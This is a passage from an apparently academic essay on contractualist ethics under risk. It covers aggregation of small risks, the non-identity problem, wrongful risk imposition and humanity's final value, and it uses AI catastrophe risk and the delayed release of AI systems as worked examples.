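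Michael Otsuka defends the ex post approach by pointing out that whoever dies will be a real person. Francis answers that none of the entrants faces a 99% risk. If Bill has a strong complaint because his number will in fact come up, he also has it when he enters alone, and we can't know what to do until after the draw. If he has it only when others enter, its strength depends on the other entrants. This reply is good only for people who accept the third step. Francis concedes that someone could reject that step, but thinks they would then need a new explanation of why a million headaches don't combine into a complaint stronger than one person's complaint about dying.

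### A rule with three kinds of strength

There seems to be a contradiction here. A small risk of death has to be strong enough to count against Ted's certain death, but too weak to stop us from sparing people broken fingers. Francis resolves this by separating three things that philosophers have meant by the strength of a complaint:

- Aggregative strength is how much a relevant complaint adds to the total.
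- Relevance-retaining strength is its ability to keep counting when a stronger complaint competes with it.
- Irrelevance-making strength is its power to stop weaker complaints from counting.

Suppose an option gives someone a probability *p* of suffering a harm *h*, and so a complaint against that option. In Francis's rule, the complaint's aggregative and irrelevance-making strengths are both *p* × *h*, the expected loss. Its relevance-retaining strength is *h*, the worst that could happen to that person. A complaint counts if its *h* is large enough compared with the greatest *p* × *h* on the other side. We then add up *p* × *h* for the complaints that count on each side, and choose the option that satisfies the side with the larger total.

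In Arthur's case, let *d* be the harm of death. Each patient has a complaint of almost *d*. Each of the 100 million people has an expected loss of only *d*/2,000,000, but their complaints count because the worst that could happen to them is also *d*. These complaints add up to 100,000,000 × *d*/2,000,000 = 50*d*, against about 10*d* for the patients, so Arthur should fund the AI research.

| Choice | Usual ex ante view | Usual ex post view | Francis's rule |
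|---|---|---|---|
| Ted, or 800 New Yorkers chosen by lottery | Ted | The 800 | The 800 |
| 100 Texans, or a 1-in-10,000 risk to all eight million New Yorkers | The Texans | The Texans | The New Yorkers |
| Unfair Lottery: Ted, or 99 million fingers | Ted | Ted | Ted |
| Fair Lottery: a random entrant, or 99 million fingers | The fingers | The entrant | The fingers |
| Arthur's ten patients, or AI research | The patients | The patients | AI research |

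The rule also handles several cases that troubled contractualists earlier. It implies that a government should protect the city from the volcano rather than cure Donald, and buy millions of malaria nets rather than spend a billion dollars on Mary. It also avoids Curran's objection about the flight path. The islander's tiny risk of death counts, but its irrelevance-making strength is too small to make the passengers' convenience irrelevant.

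When both sides face death, though, Francis's rule amounts to counting expected lives, as longtermists do. Someone who thinks it wrong to abandon ten dying patients for a one-in-two-million chance of averting a disaster will see this as a reason to reject the rule.

### What Risky Rescue shows

Curran supports the claim that tiny risks are irrelevant with a case in which Harry has a duty to cross a dangerous road to save a choking child. But an aggregationist would also say that Harry should cross, since a tiny risk to him is much less bad than the child's likely death. His duty to cross is therefore consistent with his risk being either irrelevant or relevant but outweighed.

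To tell them apart, we need a case in which many people run the risk for one child. Suppose ten million people would each have to accept a one-in-a-million chance of death to save the child, so about ten of them would probably die. The Sacrifice Test, applied to each person separately, implies that these risks can't add up to a reason against the rescue, which is hard to believe. If the rescue instead gave ten million people sore throats, anti-aggregationists would say that it should go ahead. This difference suggests that small risks of death are outweighed in Harry's case rather than irrelevant.

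Steuwer gives the best argument on Curran's side. If a person may not protect themselves from a small risk when someone else would die as a result, even though they may give their own interests extra weight, they can't complain when an impartial stranger also declines to protect them. This explains why no one person can object, but it doesn't show that an agent must ignore what happens to all of them together. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, also connects relevance with duties of rescue, but holds that these duties can depend on a whole group's interests. For example, a person might have to give up both legs to save enough other people from each losing one. Lazar thinks this is even more plausible under risk. If so, Harry's duty when he is alone doesn't settle what we may ask of ten million people. But Lazar's point also challenges Francis, who needs relevance to depend only on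 comparisons between individuals.

Francis also draws on some philosophers' view that a complaint is irrelevant only if mentioning it to the person with the stronger complaint would be disrespectful. It would be disrespectful to tell a dying man that we let him die to prevent sore throats, but it doesn't seem disrespectful to tell the Texans that we were protecting eight million people from a small risk of death, even if that was the wrong choice.

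Three years before Francis's paper, Steuwer argued against the general idea that a complaint about serious harm still matters when the harm is extremely unlikely. Suppose we can save only one of two people, and saving one of them means calling an ambulance that has a minute chance of killing a bystander. If the bystander's risk counts, we must save the other person, so the tiny risk determines who lives. Francis's rule has this implication, which is awkward because both people need help equally, but less awkward than choosing between them on the basis of a sore throat.

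### Trivial harms and statistical deaths

The rule has a more serious problem with trivial harms. Suppose one Californian, chosen at random, will be killed unless we prevent it, and we could instead spare everyone in Texas a migraine. Each Californian's risk is tiny, so the migraines count, and the rule implies that with enough Texans we should prevent the migraines. Horton (2020) argues in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* that risk cases show no partially aggregative view can be adequate. As Francis presents the objection, it is bizarre to hold that no number of trivial harms can outweigh an identified life but that enough of them can outweigh a statistical one.

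Francis answers that a person who is certain to die has a powerful complaint that nobody has when the victim is random. Our reactions to everyday cases seem to reflect this. In-flight entertainment systems make up between 0.003% and 0.01% of the world economy, and air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015. If pollution is proportional to spending, pollution from making these systems kills between 100 and 330 people a year. Yet few people think it is obvious that airlines must do without them. If manufacturing them instead leaked a chemical that was certain to kill several known people with a rare allergy, the case for stopping would seem much stronger.

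This shows that many people treat the cases differently, but not that they are right to. It is also hard to reconcile with Francis's own argument that Ted's being identified couldn't justify saving him instead of 800 others. If the cases do differ, no number of migraines can outweigh the death of one identified person, but migraines may be able to outweigh the deaths of 800 random victims.

The same feature limits the rule's support for AI safety. Suppose a death is as bad as a million migraines. Arthur's research is then worth as much as preventing 50 million migraines, so he should prefer to spare 60 million people a migraine each. Yet he should treat the ten patients rather than prevent any number of migraines, and he should fund the research rather than treat the patients. Under the rule, each option therefore loses to one of the others when they are compared in pairs.

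Steuwer raises a similar cycle against people who favour statistical lives over one person's leg. Francis replies that partial aggregation leads to cycles even without risk. Wu (2021) makes a related point in *Aggregation and Reductio*, attributing Horton's challenge to principles about choices over time that Wu thinks we should reject. They may be right that risk isn't the cause, but that is little help to a donor who has all three options in the cycle.

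### Who holds the complaint

Every ex ante view needs a way of picking out the people whose risks it compares, and the choice can change the verdict even when the facts stay the same. Francis gives the example of a virus that will kill Superman and seriously harm everyone else in a city, though each of those harms is just too small to count against a certain death. We know that Superman is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne, and think each equally likely. If we list people by their ordinary names, Clark and Bruce each have a 50% risk of death, and the others' harms count against that risk. If we list Superman, he is certain to die, and the others' harms don't count.

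Steuwer answers by using any description that picks out the same person however events turn out. Suppose a dust cloud will kill the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that person is, but they are already doomed, so they have a complaint about certain death. If a truly random roulette wheel will determine who dies, "the person whom the wheel kills" could be anyone, so each Californian has only a complaint about a small risk. Steuwer thinks the difference matters because the wheel's victim had a chance to escape, while the dust cloud's victim never did. The same reasoning applies to Rüger's case of the lost records, since the 1,000 children are doomed whether or not anyone can name them.

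Francis proposes that when everyone has the same information, each person's complaint should match their view of the risks they face. This rules out a separate complaint for "whoever loses the lottery". Francis leaves open what to do when people have different information, as in the Superman case.

Neither proposal gives clear guidance about people who have not yet been conceived. They have no view of their own risks at the time of the decision, and no present facts determine who they will be. We could describe someone as the first child born in Lagos in 2150, but many different people might fit that description. We could instead identify people by their genes, as Rethink Priorities in effect does in its argument about sperm and eggs, but almost everyone identified this way will never exist.

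Suppose a policy would cut the risk of a catastrophe in 2150 by ten percentage points. On the first method, the child in Lagos has a complaint about a 10% risk of death, provided there will be such a child. On the second, everyone has at most a negligible complaint. On the usual ex ante view, the choice of method could decide whether future people count at all against a living patient. The choice matters less on Francis's rule when both sides face death, because the expected number of deaths is the same however we divide the risk among people. But it still affects whether minor benefits to people now can outweigh future deaths, since that depends on the strongest single complaint.

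### Priority for people known to exist

A different approach starts from the fact that contractualists must justify their acts to people, and there may be nobody to justify them to. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, compares two acts. In Gun, we point a six-chamber revolver loaded with one bullet at a person and pull the trigger. In Box, we destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. The expected number of deaths is the same, so some ex post contractualists would treat the two acts alike.

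Zameska says we must destroy a box that may contain a person rather than fire a gun at someone. A standpoint is the general position from which someone might object to an act. The standpoint in Gun is definite because we know somebody occupies it, while the one in Box is indefinite. If someone is in the box, both people have equal complaints and either choice is justifiable. If the box is empty, firing the gun would endanger a person for nobody's sake. Destroying the box is therefore justifiable in either case, while firing the gun may not be.

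Zameska's view seems to have the uncomfortable consequence that, if the box has a one-in-six chance of containing 100 people, we must destroy it rather than expose one person to a one-in-six risk. Zameska attributes this to contractualism's general refusal to aggregate, and grants that some people will see it as an objection to contractualism itself. The reasoning also has a gap, because we could tell the person in front of the gun that, as far as we knew, somebody else might have been in the box. Steuwer argues that a theory meant to guide choices under risk must judge them by the available evidence, and by that standard our reason isn't a bad one just because the box turned out to be empty.

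Zameska doesn't apply the distinction to future catastrophes, but it would separate their victims by how likely they are to exist. The 100 million people in Arthur's case already exist, so their standpoints are as definite as the patients', and Zameska's priority gives the patients no advantage. People who will almost certainly be born have nearly the same standing, even though we can't name them. For people who may never exist, Zameska suggests that contractualists might give a complaint less weight the less likely it is that anyone will exist to make it. This discount would be small for children born in the next few decades, but much larger for people millions of years from now, who make up most of the population in the longtermist's calculation.

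## Wronging future people and the loss of humanity

If Curran's argument succeeds, a small chance of protecting future people can't outweigh a dying patient's complaint. But that argument is about whom to help. People may also owe others a duty not to endanger them, and they may have reasons to prevent the end of humanity that don't depend on anyone's complaint. The duty not to endanger others covers future generations only if it is possible to wrong somebody who doesn't exist yet. Curran assumed this is possible, but the non-identity problem seems to show that it isn't.

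### The non-identity problem

Kumar (2018) begins *Risking Future Generations* with a case of Derek Parfit's. A community chooses the riskier of two energy policies, which makes life somewhat better over the next hundred years and involves burying nuclear waste where there will be no earthquakes for a few centuries. Many centuries later an earthquake releases radiation, and thousands of people born afterwards develop an incurable disease that kills them at about 40. The disease has no effects until then, and their lives are worth living.

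The community seems to have wronged these people. But an energy policy affects where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few centuries it has changed who exists. None of the victims would have existed under the safer policy. If wronging someone means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, the community has wronged nobody.

One response is that the choice was wrong, but the community didn't owe it to anyone to choose differently. Kumar thinks this concedes too much, because we usually let duties we owe to particular people take priority over our other reasons. If we owe such duties only to the living, it is hard to object to a government that neglects climate change to protect living people's jobs.

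Kumar's own answer comes from *Who Can Be Wronged?* (2003). To wrong someone is to fail to act as that person is entitled to expect, and this need not leave them worse off. A driver who speeds past a parent teaching a child to ride a bike wrongs them both, even if the car misses them.

Contractualists hold that what people are entitled to expect depends on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. These principles must cover anyone who might be in a given situation, so Kumar, like Zameska, assesses them from general standpoints. The radiation victims occupy the standpoint of people who will live in the further future, and such people typically have reason not to want to die at 40. They are entitled to protection because they occupy that standpoint, whichever individuals they turn out to be.

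Kumar treats risk the same way. Suppose doctors tell a couple to take a drug for six months before conceiving, to avoid a risk of severe birth defects. The couple ignore the advice and have a healthy child. Kumar says they put their child at risk, given the evidence they had, and were lucky. This suggests an answer to the earlier question about the child born in Lagos in 2150. If a policy would expose whoever lives there to a 10% risk of death, the child's complaint is about a 10% risk, however unlikely the child's existence was.

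Parfit anticipated the objection that a person with a short but good life might be glad of the decision that led to it, and so waive any right against it. Kumar replies that the victims can still blame the community, because it showed too little concern for whoever would live later. Katz agrees that contractualists should ignore people's identities when they choose principles, but denies that this shows the community wronged the particular people who later exist. Katz argues that whether we have wronged an actual person depends on the reasons that person has. That may be right, but the policy is still impermissible, which is what a community needs to know when it decides whether to adopt it.

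### Imposing a risk and failing to prevent one

Kumar developed an account of wrongful risk in *Risking and Wronging* (2015) and summarised it in 2018. On his account, we compare a rule permitting a risky activity with the alternatives, considering some people's reasons for wanting to do it and others' reasons for wanting protection from it, discounted by the likelihood of harm. The risk is impermissible if somebody's objection to permitting it is stronger than anyone's objection to some other rule. Anyone exposed to an impermissible risk has a grievance, whether or not harm follows.

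Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, points out that the harm never happens in such cases, so they are hard to explain by the natural thought that risking a harm is wrong because causing it would be. Kumar avoids this difficulty by placing the wrong in the conduct itself. He also doesn't need to claim that a risk is a kind of harm. According to *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, that claim would mean many more actions call for compensation.

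This matters for AI because a company that builds a dangerous AI system creates the danger, while Curran's philanthropist, Arthur, could only reduce a danger he didn't create. The company therefore has to justify its actions to the people it puts at risk. The complaints against holding back would come from people who would lose the benefits of AI, not from Arthur's ten patients.

Suppose that if a company releases an AI system now, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that it kills everyone, and that another year of testing would cut this to one in 10,000. Releasing it now adds 0.09 percentage points to each person's risk of death. At $7 million a life, the figure Shulman and Thornley used, avoiding that added risk is worth $6,300 to each person. Few people would lose that much by waiting a year for a better assistant, so the company should wait.

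The result changes if the system would also help to cure diseases. A patient whose chance of surviving the year would rise by five percentage points has a complaint against the delay that is more than 50 times as strong as anyone's complaint against the release. If we compare individual complaints in pairs, the patient's is stronger, so the company is permitted to release the system and endanger eight billion people to help a few.

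A contractualist could reply that people have a stronger complaint against being endangered than against not being helped, just as a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five. But it is unclear how much stronger, since we let ambulances endanger bystanders by speeding to reach patients. A better reply is that Kumar compares each rule with its alternatives. If the company could give the patient a medical tool without releasing the riskier system, the patient has only a weak complaint against a rule forbidding that system's release. The argument therefore supports restraint mainly where a safer option would provide most of the benefits. It doesn't depend on solving the non-identity problem, because people alive today are also at risk.

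It also gives donors no reason to put AI ahead of other causes. Someone who buys malaria nets isn't exposing anybody to AI risk. Paying for research or campaigns that might make developers more careful is a way of helping people, so Curran's comparison still applies. If we can rescue only one of two people, it hardly matters that one is in danger because of somebody else's recklessness. A government deciding what developers may do is in a different position, because it has to justify its permission to everyone the developers would endanger.

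### Rights before existence

Kumar thinks our duties to future people are as stringent as our duties to each other. In *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, Floris (2026) argues that distant future people have rights against us now, but weaker ones. Floris imagines that people today can spend money either on limiting the effects of climate change on people living 2,000 years from now or on trivial benefits for themselves. They choose the trivial benefits, but a generation living a century from now solves the problem. Floris thinks people today still wronged the distant generation, and did so when they chose. If so, distant people must have rights before they exist.

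Floris argues that future people have these rights because they are "expected persons", meaning persons who are sufficiently likely to exist. Floris compares them to the dead, whose wishes we can respect although they no longer exist.

Floris argues that these rights are weaker because being an expected person matters only for the sake of being a person. When one thing is valuable for the sake of another, the second is more valuable. For example, educating a poor community is worth more than having the opportunity to do so. So when the interests at stake are equally weighty, present people come first, and a government should feed malnourished people today rather than prevent equally serious harm in the distant future. Future people can still take priority when they have much more at stake. Floris concludes that this is compatible with treating the far future as one key priority, but not with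 strong longtermism.

The argument for weaker rights is doubtful. An opportunity to educate people is worth less than educating them partly because the opportunity may come to nothing, and that reason hardly applies to people who are almost certain to exist. Floris leaves open whether moral status falls as a person's existence becomes less likely. If it does, a contractualist who has already discounted a complaint because there may be nobody to make it risks counting the same doubt twice.

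### Whether the unborn can object to extinction

Radiation harms people who exist when it escapes. Extinction would also prevent people from existing, and Kumar's answer doesn't cover that, since his standpoints don't include an interest in existing. He also accepts that if nobody ends up living in the further future, the community's choice was wrong but wronged no one in that future.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), considers four reasons why causing or allowing extinction might be wrong:

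- It would prevent a vast number of people from existing.
- It would end the only known form of intelligent life, along with civilisation and intellectual progress.
- It would cause people alive at the time physical pain or early death.
- It would cause them psychological harm, such as despair at having no successors.

Finneron-Burns argues that, under contractualism, only the physical and psychological harms to people alive at the time count against extinction. Someone we never create bears no burden. The end of civilisation is an impersonal loss, so living people have a complaint about it only to the extent that they suffer from it. It seems to follow that if everyone freely stopped having children, and nobody minded, extinction would wrong no one.

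Finneron-Burns's later book, *What We Owe to Future People* (2024), gives a contractualist account of duties between generations. Floris lists it among works that treat present and future people as moral equals. This is consistent with the earlier argument, because we can owe a decent life to people who will exist without owing it to them to bring them into existence.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that the unborn can have a complaint. They rely on Parfit's last paper, which holds that existing can be good for a person without being better for them than not existing. On this view, if we fail to create someone who would have had a good life, we haven't burdened them, but we have failed to benefit them. Beard and Kaczmarek see no reason why contractualists should count burdens and ignore benefits. They add that creating someone with a life not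 worth living would surely wrong that person, so contractualists can't dismiss every complaint about being created or not created.

The two cases aren't quite parallel, because a person with a terrible life exists and can complain about it. Beard and Kaczmarek say that the complaint of someone we don't create comes from the outcome in which that person exists and is glad to be alive. Finneron-Burns objects that if possible people have complaints, they could reject almost any principle, since nearly everything we do prevents somebody from existing. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that contractualists can give the benefit of existing, even if it is huge, less weight than benefits to people who exist anyway.

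Heikkinen's suggestion that existence may be a smaller benefit than escape from extreme poverty supports the same conclusion. One reason to think it is smaller is that people we leave in poverty suffer, while people we don't create do not.

Even if Beard and Kaczmarek are right, longtermists gain little. Possible people would have complaints about losing a tiny chance of a benefit, and those complaints might count for even less than the ones Curran found too weak.

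Kaczmarek and Beard have also argued that extinction would wrong past people who made grave sacrifices for later generations, as Fanciullo explains in *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024). On this view, somebody at least has a complaint. But it is hard to believe that making a dead person's sacrifice worthwhile matters more than saving someone's life.

### Humanity's final value

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, looks for a reason to ensure humanity's survival that doesn't depend on complaints. Frick first considers the argument from additional lives, which says we should do so because it is better if more happy people live. If that were the whole reason, many trillions of people living at once and then dying out would be no worse than the same number living over a much longer period.

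Frick rejects this argument in favour of the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding a person to the world is in itself neither good nor bad. An example of John Broome's supports this intuition. When we judge whether a safer road is worth building, we count the lives it saves but ignore the descendants those people will have, although the descendants' total well-being would usually be far greater. The intuition also helps avoid what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

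Beard and Kaczmarek think the road example has a simpler explanation, which is that we know almost nothing about how the descendants' lives will go. When we do know, as with genetic screening, we count effects on people who don't exist yet. They also object that if good lives count for nothing but bad lives still count against an outcome, adding a mostly happy population could make the world worse because a few of its members would be miserable. These are serious objections to neutrality, but Frick's own reason for preserving humanity may still hold.

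That reason is humanity's final value, the value it has for its own sake, apart from what it does for anyone. Frick points to human capacities for complex language, rational thought and moral concern, and for art, music and science. As with a great work of art or a culture, the right response to this value includes wanting humanity to last, but not wanting as many people as possible to exist.

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns questions whether Frick can separate preserving humanity from creating people. We can protect the Great Sphinx of Giza without building more sphinxes, but people die, so humanity is more like a forest that survives only if somebody keeps planting trees. Preserving it requires creating people, though not as many as possible. Frick needs to say how many are enough, since a last man and woman who could barely feed themselves and have children would hardly preserve what Frick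 values.

It is also unclear what has to survive for humanity to continue. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason. The species would continue, but without the abilities that seemed to make it valuable. If those abilities are what matter, humanity might continue without human beings. This affects how bad an AI takeover would be, because AI systems that killed everyone might still reason and make art. Someone who wants to conserve what already exists can resist the conclusion that humanity might continue in this way. Mogensen (2023) observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that such a person would naturally count only beings whose minds and bodies resemble ours, and exclude radically alien successors.

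Fanciullo raises a different problem for Frick's appeal to humanity's final value. Suppose everyone in the future will have a life barely worth living. Presumably it would be better for humanity to continue than to die out. Now suppose we replace these lives, one at a time, with lives slightly too bad to be worth living. At some point the bad lives slightly outweigh the good ones. If humanity's final value still makes survival better, it is compensating for lives that are, taken together, bad. If it doesn't, Fanciullo says, Frick needs an arbitrary rule about when final value counts.

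Frick can probably accept that final value makes up for a very slight balance of bad over good. He already says that very bad lives would outweigh or cancel the reason to preserve humanity, so he needn't accept that humanity should survive however bad life becomes. But he still has to say how much badness it would take to outweigh or cancel that reason.

In Scanlon's contractualism, people can reject a principle only for personal reasons. Humanity's final value gives no one a complaint, so it can't be a ground for rejection. It can count only indirectly, because people may object to a rule that would stop them from protecting something they rightly value. Their objection could justify letting donors spend their own money on preventing extinction, but not requiring them to. Frick can accept a stronger duty because he thinks complaints are only part of morality.

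Final value also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of future lives. Once there are enough people for humanity to flourish, a trillion more living at the same time add nothing to the reason for preserving it. A longer future may matter more than a shorter one, but Frick can't multiply a tiny reduction in risk by 100 trillion lives. Without that multiplication, the reason to preserve humanity may be strong, but it no longer outweighs everything else.

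Whether humanity's value can outweigh a present person's strong complaint depends on how we weigh the two kinds of reason. If duties we owe to particular people take priority, as Kumar suggests, we should help the patient. The comparison with art supports the same conclusion, since few people would leave somebody in a burning museum to save a painting. But humanity may be worth far more than any painting, and someone who accepts Frick's broader view can weigh its value against a patient's life.

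Suppose we could measure humanity's final value and the value of individual lives on one scale, and a donor must either save ten patients or cut the risk of extinction by one in two million. Humanity's final value would have to exceed that of 20 million lives before the donor should choose to cut the risk. If a government could cut the risk by a whole percentage point for the same money, the threshold would be only 1,000 lives. Many people would say humanity's survival is worth at least 1,000 lives, even if they give no weight to how many people might live in the future.
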